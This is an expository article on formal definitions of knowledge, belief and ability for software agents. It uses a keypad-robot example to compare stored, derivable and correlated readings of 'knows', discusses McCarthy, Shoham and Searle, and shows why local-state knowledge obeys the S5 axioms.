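# Formal definitions of knowledge, belief and ability for software agents

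## What is unclear when we say that a program knows, believes or can do something?

A formal definition of knowledge, belief or ability is a rule, in logic or mathematics, for deciding whether a sentence such as "the program knows that the door is locked" is true of a given piece of software. The logic behind many of these rules goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1962 described what someone knows by the set of situations that are possible as far as that person can tell (Wooldridge and Jennings, *Intelligent agents*, 1995). By the mid-1980s computer scientists had adopted the idea for practical reasons, and Davis and Morgenstern's *Epistemic Logic and its Applications* describes several of them. A planner that lacks information has to work out how to get it before acting on it. To prove that a network protocol is correct, one generally has to show which processor has which information when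 the protocol ends. Much of computer security consists of preventing people without the password from finding out what it protects.

An ascription is a statement that a particular system knows, believes or can do something. Engineers make ascriptions often, mostly without harm. But the everyday words in them have several meanings, so the same ascription can be true in one sense and false in another, even for a very simple robot.

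### A robot at a keypad

The robot stands in front of a locked door with a keypad. The code is 1, 2 or 3. The robot's memory holds only the latest reading of a sensor on the bolt, which is either "locked" or "open", and a count of failed tries. Its program enters the codes in ascending order and stops when the sensor reads "open". The keypad allows any number of tries unless an example sets a limit.

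An engineer watching the robot might say that it knows the door is locked, or that it can open the door. After it fails twice, she might add that it believes the code is 3. These remarks sound natural, but each can be interpreted in more than one way, and whether it is true under each interpretation depends on a different fact.

| Remark | Reading | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "It knows the door is locked" | Stored | The memory holds an entry that stands for the sentence "the door is locked" |
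| | Derivable | The sentence follows from entries that the memory holds |
| | Correlated | The memory is in a state that occurs only when the door is locked |
| "It believes the code is 3" | Stored | The memory holds an entry that stands for "the code is 3" |
| | Derivable | That sentence follows from entries that the memory holds |
| "It can open the door" | Some code works | There is a code that would open the door if the robot entered it |
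| | Known code | The robot knows which code that is |
| | Sure plan | The robot has a plan that opens the door whichever code is right |
| | Usual success | The robot opens the door on most occasions |

The literature is divided over what "knows" means. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted two conceptions. On the usual one, a machine knows a fact if it encodes the fact as a sentence or can derive such a sentence from others. On his alternative, whether it knows the fact depends on how the machine's state relates to the state of its surroundings over time. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, divided the field in the same way.

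The two conceptions give different answers once the hardware is imperfect. Suppose the robot has just entered 1 and the door has stayed shut, so its memory holds the reading "locked" and a count of 1. Suppose also that the sensor sometimes sticks and keeps reporting "locked" after the bolt has slid back. On the stored conception, the robot knows that the door is locked, because the entry is in its memory (and happens to be true). On the correlated conception, it does not know this, because its memory could hold the same contents with the door open. If the code had been 1 and the sensor had stuck, the door would now be open, but the program would have counted the successful try as a failure.

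Conversely, a system can know something on the correlated reading and nothing on the stored reading. Davis and Morgenstern consider a mercury thermometer whose column stands at 20 degrees. The column stands there only when the room is at 20 degrees, so on the correlated reading the thermometer knows the temperature. On that reading it also knows that the temperature is above 10 degrees and that any ice lying open in the room is melting. It contains no sentences, so on the stored reading it knows nothing. *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) relies on the fact that a machine can have correlated knowledge without storing any formulas as data. Some people will find it absurd to say that a thermometer knows anything. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that their own correlated notion is external. A designer can use it to reason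 about the system, but a machine cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense.

Belief does not fit the strict form of the correlated reading, because beliefs can be false and a memory state that occurs only when a fact holds cannot be wrong about that fact. The stored and derivable readings can still give different results. Suppose the designer gives the robot a belief base, a set of sentences that the program stores and consults for information about the world, and that after two failures the base contains "the code is 1, 2 or 3", "the code is not 1" and "the code is not 2". On the stored reading, the robot does not believe that the code is 3, because no such sentence is in the base, but on the derivable reading it does. "Derivable" can itself mean either what follows in logic or what this program's own rules can produce. Wooldridge and Jennings describe a model of belief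 by Kurt Konolige that uses the program's own rules, which may be incomplete. Without a rule for eliminating alternatives, the robot could never derive "the code is 3", even though it follows logically from the belief base.

Whether the robot "can" do something depends on the information it has as well as the physical facts. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that most work on planning assumed an agent that knows everything relevant, whereas a real agent must check both that a plan's physical prerequisites hold and that it has the information to carry the plan out. At the start of its task, the robot meets every physical prerequisite, because it has a working arm and some code opens the door, but it does not know which code.

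Now suppose the keypad shuts down for good after two failed tries, and the three codes are equally likely. The robot can open the door in the sense that some code works, but it cannot in the sense of having a plan that is sure to succeed, because any two codes leave out a third. It will succeed in two cases out of three, which many people would call "usually". Without the limit, the robot has a sure plan even though it does not know the code when it starts, because trying the codes in order opens the door by the third try at the latest.

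Ambiguity in "knows" can also make "can" ambiguous. After two failures on the unlimited keypad, the memory holds a count of 2, and with a sound sensor that state occurs only when the code is 3. But no entry in the original robot's memory stands for "the code is 3". Whether the robot knows which code works therefore depends on the meaning of "knows", and so does whether it "can" open the door in the sense that requires knowing the code.

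### Ambiguity and vagueness

It is tempting to file all this under "these words are vague". That is the wrong diagnosis, and it leads to the wrong repair.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 180 centimetres tall: there is no absolute answer to whether to call him tall, and people give competing verdicts. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. "Bald" looks vague but not ambiguous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) notes, and "bat" is ambiguous but not vague. Vagueness and ambiguity both differ from generality. "Cousin" covers men and women, but it has one meaning, and a listener can understand "Sue is visiting her cousin" without knowing the cousin's sex. To understand a sentence containing "bank", the listener has to pick a meaning. *From Contract Drafting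 to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook on the wording of software requirements and legal contracts, draws this contrast between "cousin" and "bank".

"Usually" in "it usually opens the door" is vague. Success two times out of three is a fair borderline case, and a designer can deal with it by naming a figure, say 95 times in 100. The choice of figure is somewhat arbitrary, but moving it a little changes the verdict only for robots whose success rate is close to it. "Knows" in "it knows the door is locked" is ambiguous, and naming a figure does not help. The robot with the sticking sensor clearly stores the sentence, and what it stores is clearly not correlated with the fact, so the designer has to choose which meaning of "knows" to use. "Can" is ambiguous too, with at least four meanings, and one of them, usual success, is also vague.

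Another reason this ambiguity is hard to notice is that the meanings of "knows" are closely related and tend to be true together in a robot that works properly. The meanings of "bank", by contrast, are unrelated, so context nearly always shows which one is meant. Linguists call a word with several related meanings polysemous. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, judged polysemy a much larger problem in requirements than unrelated meanings, because a reader needs more detailed context to resolve it. Berry and colleagues give an example similar to the problem with "can". "This is a fast car" may describe how fast a particular car is going now, or how fast cars of its class can go, whether or not they ever do.

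In engineering, the harm comes from people not realizing that they disagree. Berry and colleagues use the term "unconscious disambiguation" for when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. Two programmers can then build parts of one system on different assumptions, each confident that their part is right. The best-known example, which both the handbook and the inspection paper take from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, is a requirement to shut off the pumps to a water tank if the water level stayed above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The level varies continuously, so "stayed above" might refer to the mean over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without raising the question. Under that reading, if the tank has large, rapid waves, the surface can keep dipping below 100 metres while the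 water is dangerously high, and the pumps keep running. Berry and colleagues admit that they had read the requirement the same way and seen no ambiguity, since the text did not mention waves.

The same thing can happen with the requirement "The robot shall enter a code only when it knows that the door is locked." The programmer writes a check that the latest reading is "locked". The tester jams the sensor so that it keeps reading "locked", opens the door by hand, sees the robot still entering codes, and files a defect report. The programmer rejects the report because the latest reading in memory was "locked" every time. Both have followed the requirement as they understand it, and neither has any reason to suspect that they disagree about the word "knows". The programmer takes it to mean that the robot has "locked" in memory, while the tester takes it to mean that the door must also be locked.

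Careful proofreading would probably not have prevented such misunderstandings. Kamsties and colleagues report that one requirements document contained 4 purely linguistic ambiguities and 54 that only readers who knew the setting or the other requirements could notice. The standard of the engineers' association IEEE counts a requirements document as unambiguous if every requirement in it has only one interpretation. Berry and colleagues object that no document meets this standard, since somebody will always read it differently, and they settle for documents that enough of the relevant people understand in the same way.

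Engineers most often recommend formal languages as the remedy for ambiguity. These languages force the writer to choose one meaning, but not necessarily the right one. Kamsties and colleagues warn that someone translating an ambiguous requirement into a formal language may misread it without noticing and produce a version that is unambiguous but wrong. The client's experts often cannot read the formal version well enough to catch the error. In *Formal Methods in DAI*, a survey of logics for distributed artificial intelligence, Singh, Rao and Georgeff observe that formalization sometimes removes a harmful ambiguity and sometimes drops a nuance that somebody wanted. If the nuance matters, they advise looking for another formalization.

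### States, runs and operators

Stating any of these readings exactly requires describing what the robot's memory holds, what the world is like, and how else things might have gone. Fagin and colleagues set out a framework for this that much of the later work uses.

An agent's local state is everything its memory and sensors hold at one moment. The robot's local state is a pair such as (locked, 1), which means that its sensor reads "locked" and it has failed one try. A global state combines the local state with the state of the environment, here the code and the bolt's actual position. A run is one complete possible history of the system, written as a sequence of global states. The system model is the mathematical description of all the runs that count as possible.

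*Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives the usual account, in which the program and its context together determine the runs. The context is what the designer assumes about the starting conditions and the surroundings. For the robot, we assume that the code never changes, the keypad works, the sensor is accurate and nobody else touches the door. That leaves three runs, one for each code. The table shows the local state at each step. Because the sensor is accurate, its reading always matches the bolt's position.

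| Step | Code is 1 | Code is 2 | Code is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (locked, 0) | (locked, 0) | (locked, 0) |
| 1 | (open, 0) | (locked, 1) | (locked, 1) |
| 2 | (open, 0) | (open, 1) | (locked, 2) |
| 3 | (open, 0) | (open, 1) | (open, 2) |

Nothing changes after step 3. The model contains nine different global states: two in the run where the code is 1, three where it is 2 and four where it is 3. There are only six different local states, so the robot's local state does not always determine the global state, which is why it is worth asking what the robot knows. The local state (locked, 0), for instance, belongs to three global states.

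The robot does not store the step number shown in the table. In this framework, the designer uses time to describe the system, and the agent need not have a clock. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* points out that a local state also need not record the earlier ones. Once the door is open, the robot's memory stays the same forever, for example at (open, 1), and does not record how long ago the bolt moved.

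A formula is a sentence in the formal language, and it is true or false at a given state. The formula *locked* is true at six of the nine global states, and *the code is 2* is true at the three in the middle column. Checking an ordinary fact like these usually requires looking only at the global state (*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, 2013). Other formulas concern a whole run. For example, "the door is open sooner or later" is true of all three runs. A designer who requires this formula to be true of every run has written a specification, which is a statement, in a formal language, of what must be true of a system or of its possible histories.

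An operator makes a new formula out of an old one. "Not" is an operator, and so are K, for "the agent knows that", and B, for "the agent believes that". If *locked* stands for "the door is locked", then K *locked* means that the robot knows that the door is locked. These operators can also apply to their own results, so K K *locked* means that the robot knows that it knows the door is locked. The logic must give that formula a truth value too.

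Whether "not *p*" is true at a state depends only on whether *p* is true there, but the truth of K *p* depends on other states as well. Wooldridge and Jennings explain which ones with a card game. A poker player who holds the ace of spades could write every possible deal on its own slip of paper, then throw away each slip that conflicts with what she knows, beginning with all those on which she does not hold that ace. She knows or believes whatever is true on every remaining slip.

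The robot's pile has nine slips, one for each global state. Suppose the code is 2 and one try has failed, so the local state is (locked, 1). The designer discards every slip with a different local state, which leaves two, one with code 2 and one with code 3. The door is locked on both, so K *locked* is true. The code is 2 on only one of them, so K *the code is 2* is false, even though the code is 2. Logicians call this quantifying over the states that the agent cannot rule out, and K *p* is true if *p* is true in all of them. The definition does not require the robot to contain any slips or to rule out any states itself.

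The pile depends on two choices, and disputes about what a program knows are often disputes about one of them. One choice is the test for discarding a slip. The robot example used sameness of local state, which gives the correlated reading of "knows". Another test would keep every slip that is compatible with the sentences in a belief base. The other choice is which slips are in the pile to begin with. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* points out that nobody can determine the result of a test for knowledge without the other possible runs of the system. Adding the sticking sensor to the model creates a new run in which the code is 1, the door opens at step 1, and the memory then holds (locked, 1). At that local state three slips now remain instead of two, and the door is open on one of them, so K *locked* has become false even though the robot's memory is the same.

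An axiom is a formula that the logic treats as true at every state, whatever sentence one puts in for *p*. The most familiar axiom about knowledge is

K *p* → *p*

or in words, whatever the agent knows is true. It holds for the robot because the slip for the actual state always survives its own test. B normally has no such axiom. If the designer's pile leaves out the sticking sensor while the real sensor sticks, the actual state is not in the pile at all, and B *locked* can be true in front of an open door. Wooldridge and Jennings report that researchers usually accept this axiom as the one that separates knowledge from belief.

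Agreeing on axioms does not settle which reading of "knows" is meant. Davis and Morgenstern compare two definitions, one on which a program knows whatever follows from a set of true sentences, and one on which a device knows whatever is true whenever it is in its present state. They show that both satisfy the same five axioms, among them K *p* → *p*. Two engineers could therefore accept the same axioms and still give opposite answers about the robot with the sticking sensor. To settle the matter, they would need a grounding, which is a stated rule for which states of the real program make K *locked* true.

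## What must a definition supply before a mental word is applied to a program?

A definition of a mental word must be informative as well as precise. Suppose an engineer says that the keypad robot "believes the code is 3" whenever its battery is less than half full. This definition settles every case, but the word "believes" tells us nothing beyond the battery level.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the classic defence of mental words for machines, McCarthy (1979) called ascribing a mental quality to a machine legitimate if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. He called the ascription useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, work out its past or future behaviour, or repair it. An ascription can be legitimate but not very useful. McCarthy thought ascriptions most straightforward for machines of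 known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for systems whose structure is largely unknown.

McCarthy gave several reasons why a programmer might want to ascribe beliefs to a program even when she has its complete code and could simulate it. She usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment. The simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations proves a general statement about the program. Ascribing beliefs also helps with repairs. Suppose a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, refuses to run somebody's job. The system may believe that he does not want to run, that he has just run, or that his quota is used up. A maintainer can often test these hypotheses while understanding surprisingly little of how the system works internally.

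McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat that switches the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, "the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because "the room is too cold" is a sentence in our language, not the thermostat's. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to study thermostats and that he was partly being provocative, but he saw a modest benefit in ascribing them, because the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure and represent temperature in quite different ways.

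The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended a similar position in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. According to Shoham's summary in *Agent-oriented programming* (1993), the issue for Dennett is whether we can coherently view a system this way, not whether it "really" has intentions.

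McCarthy agreed with Dennett's reasons but wanted criteria for ascribing particular mental qualities to particular machines. He thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. Their beliefs were nearly all about single positions, and no program of the time could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn which White might put under pressure. Two people who both take the intentional stance towards a chess program can still disagree about which beliefs it has, so they need a way to compare one list of beliefs with another.

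### McCarthy's two kinds of definition

A designer who knows the structure of a particular machine can specify which sentences it believes in which states. McCarthy wrote this as a predicate B(*s*, *p*), meaning that the machine believes sentence *p* in state *s*. He thought it impossible to write a single predicate that would cover every machine in every environment. He instead proposed a second-order structural definition, a set of criteria for judging candidate predicates, written β(*W*, *M*, B) and meaning that B is a good account of the beliefs of machine *M* in world *W*. An account is good if the beliefs it ascribes, which need not be true, agree with our ideas of what *M* would believe.

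McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs to a machine are deliberately loose. The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, be as consistent as possible, and change for sensible reasons such as observation, communication or inference. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. Its assertions should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. An account that explains the same behaviour with fewer beliefs is better, so we ascribe none to a stone. McCarthy rejected definitions in terms of behaviour alone because one mental quality can keep another from showing. For example, a person may think you stupid but be too polite to say so.

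To illustrate the criteria, suppose two engineers each write a predicate B for the keypad robot. One ascribes beliefs about the code and says that the robot enters the lowest code it still considers possible. The other ascribes beliefs about failed attempts and a goal of trying the codes in order.

| Local state | Beliefs about the code | Beliefs about tries |
|---|---|---|
| (locked, 0) | The door is locked; the code is 1, 2 or 3 | The door is locked; no try has failed |
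| (locked, 1) | The door is locked; the code is 2 or 3 | The door is locked; one try has failed |
| (locked, 2) | The door is locked; the code is 3 | The door is locked; two tries have failed |

Both accounts are consistent, change with observation, explain every key the robot presses, and ascribe the same number of sentences. McCarthy's rule for such cases is that a system believes *p* in a given state if every reasonably good predicate ascribes *p* to it there. By this rule the robot believes that the door is locked, but after two failures it does not believe that the code is 3, because the account in terms of tries does not ascribe that belief.

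McCarthy expected radically different but equally good accounts to be rare for systems of practical interest. He compared the problem to solving a cryptogram, where the solver never proves that her solution is the only one, but a second almost never turns up unless the cryptogram is very short. A robot with six local states is comparable to a very short cryptogram, so several accounts may fit it equally well. McCarthy may well be right about larger programs, but he offered no proof. He conceded that it would be somewhat embarrassing if a program were built to store its beliefs as sentences and the criteria picked out an entirely different set.

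His other tool is definition relative to an approximate theory. He argued that some concepts have a meaning only inside a simplified theory and cannot be defined more precisely than the theory allows. One of his examples was a deliberate action, an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. Testing this condition requires changing the intentions and holding everything else fixed, which a theory makes possible when it describes the situation by separate quantities. Suppose the theory contains the law *u* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), with *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5, and that *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1. Within the theory, if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5. In the world, someone could object that changing *x* would have changed *y* as well.

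The same difficulty arises with the claim "if the robot had believed at the start that the code was 3, it would have entered 3 first". In the account that ascribes beliefs about the code, this is true, because changing only that belief makes the robot enter 3. But no state of the program matches that change. The program enters 3 first only if the count is set to 2, and then its memory is exactly as it would be after two failures. The claim therefore has a definite truth value in the theory but no obvious translation into the code, which McCarthy did not regard as a defect. Two ski instructors who watch a film of a pupil falling can agree that he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, because they share a theory of skiing. Whether to accept that theory is a separate question, and the answer depends on how well the theory fits a large range of cases.

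### Shoham's three conditions

McCarthy's criteria apply to ascriptions that somebody makes about a finished machine. A programmer can skip that step by naming a part of her program "belief". The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about this habit in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), where he called such names wishful mnemonics. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, they were one of the three mistakes his paper concentrated on. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as typical cases, in which the programmer has no evidence that the part does what the word means, but anyone reading the code tends to assume it does.

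Shoham took the complaint seriously because he was proposing to build mental words into a programming language. If the labels were arbitrary, he noted, a programmer could exchange "belief" and "commitment", or call the two components "F112" and "F358", and lose nothing. He asked for three things before anyone applies a mental word to a component of a machine:

- a precise theory of the mental category, with a clear semantics (a rule for when its formulas are true) and a rough match to the common use of the word;
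- a demonstration that the component obeys the theory;
- a demonstration that the theory does nontrivial work in analysing or designing the machine.

The demand for a semantics comes from a later slogan of McDermott's, "No Notation without Denotation". Shoham coined a companion slogan, "No Notation without Exploitation", for the demand that the theory be put to use.

His example of a mental description that isn't useful is that of a light switch. We can coherently treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. Flicking it is our way of telling it what we want. But we already understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply, so attributing beliefs to the switch gains us nothing. Whether a mental description is useful depends on who is using it. McCarthy pointed out in 1980 that a child who doesn't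 know how a thermostat works can follow the explanation that a candle held under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot.

Shoham's successful example is knowledge in distributed protocols, the rules by which separate processors exchange messages. Researchers trying to prove such protocols correct noticed that they reasoned informally about what each processor knew. They would say, for example, that processor A does not yet know that the network is back up, and that B knows A does not know this, so B will not send the next message. To make this reasoning exact, they borrowed Hintikka's logic of knowledge.

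The match with common usage is imperfect. In the logic usually used for these protocols, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows (logical omniscience), and whenever it does not know something, it knows that it does not. Shoham considered this harmless for these protocols, because the processors' knowledge was so simple that the effort of drawing conclusions did not matter. But logical omniscience makes the logic useless for cryptographic protocols based on number theory, because an eavesdropper who knew the product of two large primes would automatically know the primes, and the protocol's security depends on how hard they are to find. Whether a theory of knowledge is close enough to the ordinary notion therefore depends on the application, and Shoham left that judgement to whoever uses the theory.

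The researchers could easily show that the processors obey the theory, because they defined knowledge by sameness of local state, as in the keypad example, and the axioms follow from that definition. Talking about knowledge is useful because, although one could in principle replace every statement about knowledge with one about the processors' states, the replacements would be complicated and would lose the intuition behind the proofs.

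### Shoham's own framework under the same conditions

In Shoham's agent-oriented programming, an agent is by definition anything whose state the programmer chooses to describe in terms of beliefs, commitments, capabilities and the like. The formal language has three basic operators, each with a time attached:

- B(*t*, *a*, *p*): at time *t*, agent *a* believes *p*.
- OBL(*t*, *a*, *b*, *p*): at time *t*, agent *a* has an obligation to agent *b* to make *p* true.
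- CAN(*t*, *a*, *p*): at time *t*, agent *a* is capable of *p*.

Shoham defined a decision as an agent's obligation to itself, OBL(*t*, *a*, *a*, *p*), and imposed three constraints. Internal consistency means that an agent's beliefs do not contradict one another, and neither do its obligations. Good faith means that an agent obliged to make *p* true believes that it can do so and that *p* will hold. Introspection means that, for any obligation, an agent correctly believes either that it has the obligation or that it lacks it.

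These constraints are weak, as Shoham said, but they prevent a programmer from swapping the labels. Under good faith, an agent that is obliged to bring something about believes that it will happen. But an agent can believe that the sun will rise without being obliged to make it rise. A programmer who swapped "belief" and "obligation" would get an agent obliged to bring about everything it believes. The constraints are less good at separating belief from other attitudes. Taken alone, B only has to be consistent, and a list of hopes can be consistent too. Shoham added that beliefs persist until the agent learns something that contradicts them, but he did not formalize this.

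Shoham's framework falls short on semantics. Wooldridge and Jennings remark that he gave none for its logic, though the logic appears to be based on earlier work by Thomas and colleagues. Later agent languages do have a semantics. Shoham could reply that his article was mainly about the programming language and that his group was treating the logic elsewhere.

Shoham deliberately left capability undefined. He mentioned the proposal that an agent can do something if it would do it on deciding to, noted that philosophers have objections, and introduced CAN only as notation. Suppose the robot at the keypad starts at time 5 and makes one try per time step. It has time for two tries, so, as with the keypad that shuts down after two failures, CAN(5, robot, *the door is open at time 7*) is true if it is enough that some code works, and false if the robot needs a sure plan. Shoham's constraints don't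 determine which reading a designer should use.

The demonstration that a component obeys the theory falls to AGENT-0, the simple language that Shoham built on the framework. An AGENT-0 agent keeps separate databases of beliefs, commitments and capabilities. At regular intervals it reads its messages, updates the databases, and carries out the commitments that have fallen due. Its programmer writes rules for taking on new commitments. Shoham required the operations on the databases to respect the logic, but he did not prove that they do, and the fit is uneven:

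- **Consistency of beliefs.** The belief database holds only simple facts and their negations. An agent accepts whatever it hears and deletes a belief that directly contradicts the news. If the keypad robot ran on AGENT-0 and its database held "the door is locked", a message that the door is not locked would remove the entry. A message that the door is open would leave it in place, because to the interpreter these are two unrelated facts.
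- **Consistency of obligations.** The interpreter refuses an action that the agent has promised to refrain from. For other incompatible actions, the programmer has to write the conflict into the capability database, for example that the robot can rotate its wheelbase only if it has no commitment to service the wheelbase at that time.
- **Good faith.** The interpreter checks that the agent is capable of an action before adding the commitment, and cancels the commitment if a change of belief removes the capability. No step of the update adds the belief that the action will take place.
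- **Introspection.** The belief database cannot contain a sentence about the agent's own commitments. The interpreter looks them up in the commitment database, so the constraint holds only if the designer counts a successful lookup as a belief.

Shoham's evidence that the theory is useful is mostly a small airline-booking program, in which confirming a reservation means committing to issue a boarding pass an hour before the flight. He also reported about half a dozen projects experimenting with variants of the language. This is some support, but it is weaker than for the protocols, where the logic of knowledge had yielded proofs. Shoham acknowledged the gap, listing among the open problems how to tie belief and commitment to machine states as firmly as the protocol researchers had tied knowledge. He doubted that general constraints on mental states would be enough to locate the beliefs of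 a device built without a belief database, such as a camera.

### Analysing the common notion or replacing it

A definition of belief may be an analysis, which tries to say what people already mean by the word. A single clear counterexample can refute it. Or the definition may be a stipulation, which gives the word a new meaning for some purpose. A stipulation cannot be false, but it can be useless or misleading.

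McCarthy leaned towards analysis. He judged a predicate by how well it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, and he thought those ideas more stable than any formula. He compared this with length. If physicists define length by a certain platinum bar and later accept an improved definition, the bar was never quite what they meant by "length". For individual programs, though, he expected designers to build in precise axioms without claiming that these capture belief in general. Shoham went further towards stipulation. He held that there is no uniquely correct list of mental categories and no right list of properties for any of them, and he expected different applications to need different ones.

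If a definition were purely stipulative, there would be no reason to use the word "belief" rather than "F112". Shoham requires a rough match with common usage, so his definitions are only partly stipulative. Rudolf Carnap called this kind of definition an explication, which replaces an inexact concept with an exact one similar enough to be used in its place. The danger is that people will keep drawing conclusions that held only for the old concept. For example, someone who reads that an AGENT-0 robot believes the door is locked will expect it to give up that belief when told the door is open, but the interpreter does not guarantee this. The formal theory must support each such inference, however natural it sounds.

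The philosopher John Searle objected to applying mental words to programs at all. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that running a program is never by itself enough for understanding, since a person could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and give perfect answers without understanding any Chinese. He considered it a metaphor to say that an automatic door knows when to open or that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. In his view, we find it natural to extend our own mental states to tools because they serve our purposes. A real belief, he held, has content that is correct or incorrect depending on how things are, and a thermostat has nothing of the kind. In a later passage, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he counted McCarthy's claim among the exaggerated ones made for computers, though he admired McCarthy's courage in making it.

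In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) argued that belief is worth ascribing to a system only where it best expresses what somebody knows about the system and the ascribed beliefs satisfy suitable axioms. He replied that Searle had misunderstood him as claiming that telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. He compared including thermostats among systems with beliefs to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody needs a number system for sets that small, but the theory is simpler if it covers them.

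Defenders of such definitions can add that the definitions make no claim about inner experience. McCarthy's criteria for belief concern consistency, change, action and economy, and Shoham's constraints concern relations between beliefs, obligations and capabilities. A system could meet all of them without feeling anything. This answers the worry that the engineer is crediting a thermostat with sensations of cold, but not Searle's main complaint, which was that the thermostat's states are not about anything.

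How much that complaint matters depends on what the engineer is claiming. Searle was attacking the claim that computers understand in exactly the sense people do. If they "understand" only in the sense a door does, he said, the issue is not worth discussing. Shoham's conditions require only a rough correspondence, so an engineer who adopts them need not make the claim Searle attacked. The complaint applies more strongly to McCarthy, because he called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as about a person. If a householder believes the room is too cold, we can expect that she may put on a sweater, complain, or say so when asked, but if a thermostat believes it, we can expect only that it will signal the furnace. McCarthy would not deny a machine one mental quality because it lacks others, but he did not say how much of the information about the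 householder must also be true of the thermostat.

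## When does a program know something?

McCarthy thought it impossible to write one predicate that would pick out the beliefs of every machine in every environment. One definition of knowledge, however, comes close to being this general. It applies to any machine whose possible histories somebody has described.

The definition is a formal version of the correlated reading of "knows", which Rosenschein contrasted with the usual view that a machine knows the sentences it stores or can derive. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, explained that the usual view works poorly for robots because a machine that must react continuously and quickly often does not have time to derive what it needs from a database of sentences, or to keep the database up to date as the world changes.

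On the correlated reading, a value in memory matters because it stands for a definite condition in the world and the designer has built the machine so that the condition holds whenever the memory has that value. Infinitely many facts may follow from the condition, but they take up none of the machine's time or memory because it never has to record them.

### Sameness of local state

To make "correlated" exact, call two global states *s* and *t* indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both, and write *s* ~ *t*. Then:

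K *p* is true at *s* if and only if *p* is true at every possible global state *t* such that *s* ~ *t*.

This is information-based knowledge. For the keypad robot with a sound sensor, it gives the following results.

| Local state | Global states that share it | What the robot knows |
|---|---|---|
| (locked, 0) | Door locked; code 1, 2 or 3 | The door is locked |
| (open, 0) | Door open; code 1 | The door is open; the code is 1 |
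| (locked, 1) | Door locked; code 2 or 3 | The door is locked; the code is not 1 |
| (open, 1) | Door open; code 2 | The door is open; the code is 2 |
| (locked, 2) | Door locked; code 3 | The door is locked; the code is 3 |
| (open, 2) | Door open; code 3 | The door is open; the code is 3 |

At the start, three global states share the robot's local state. The door is locked in all three, but the code differs between them, so the robot knows the door is locked but does not know the code. After two failures only one global state remains, so the robot knows the code is 3.

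No memory cell holds a 3 at that point, and a count of 2 implies that the code is 3 only because the program tries the codes in ascending order. If the designer rewrites the program to try them in descending order, the memory contents (locked, 2) occur only when the code is 1, so the robot knows that the code is 1. If she is modelling a batch of robots, some of which try the codes in ascending order and some in descending order, and their memory doesn't record which, then a robot at (locked, 2) knows only that the code is not 2.

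The designer also has to decide what belongs in the local state. The rule of thumb in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) is to include the information the agent may use when deciding what to do. Halpern and Moses left the decision open in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). The designer assigns each processor a "view", and the processor knows whatever holds at all points where it has the same view. The view can be the processor's current state, part of its memory, or its complete history, meaning everything it started with and has observed since.

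The choice of view matters when a program erases information. Suppose the program resets the count to 0 once the door opens. If the code is 3, the robot knows this at (locked, 2) but no longer knows it one step later, because (open, 0) occurs with all three codes. If the robot's view were the complete history, it would still know the code, but the program couldn't use that knowledge.

### Why this knowledge obeys S5

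Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, which means that *s* ~ *s* for every global state *s*, that *t* ~ *s* whenever *s* ~ *t*, and that *s* ~ *u* whenever *s* ~ *t* and *t* ~ *u*. It therefore sorts the global states into separate groups, which for the robot are the six rows of the table. K *p* is true at a state if *p* is true at every state in that state's group. Four properties of K follow from this definition.

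- Truth: K *p* → *p*. The actual state belongs to its own group, so whatever is true throughout the group is true there.
- Closure under consequence: (K *p* and K(*p* → *q*)) → K *q*. If *p* and *p* → *q* are true at every state in the group, then so is *q*. After one failure, the robot knows that the code is not 1, and that if the code is not 1 then it is 2 or 3, so it knows that the code is 2 or 3.
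- Positive introspection: K *p* → K K *p*. All the states in a group have the same group. If *p* is true throughout it, then K *p* is true at each of its states, which is what K K *p* means.
- Negative introspection: not K *p* → K not K *p*. If *p* is false at even one state in the group, then K *p* is false at all of them. At the start, the robot does not know that the code is 1. This is so at all three states it cannot tell apart, so it knows that it does not know.

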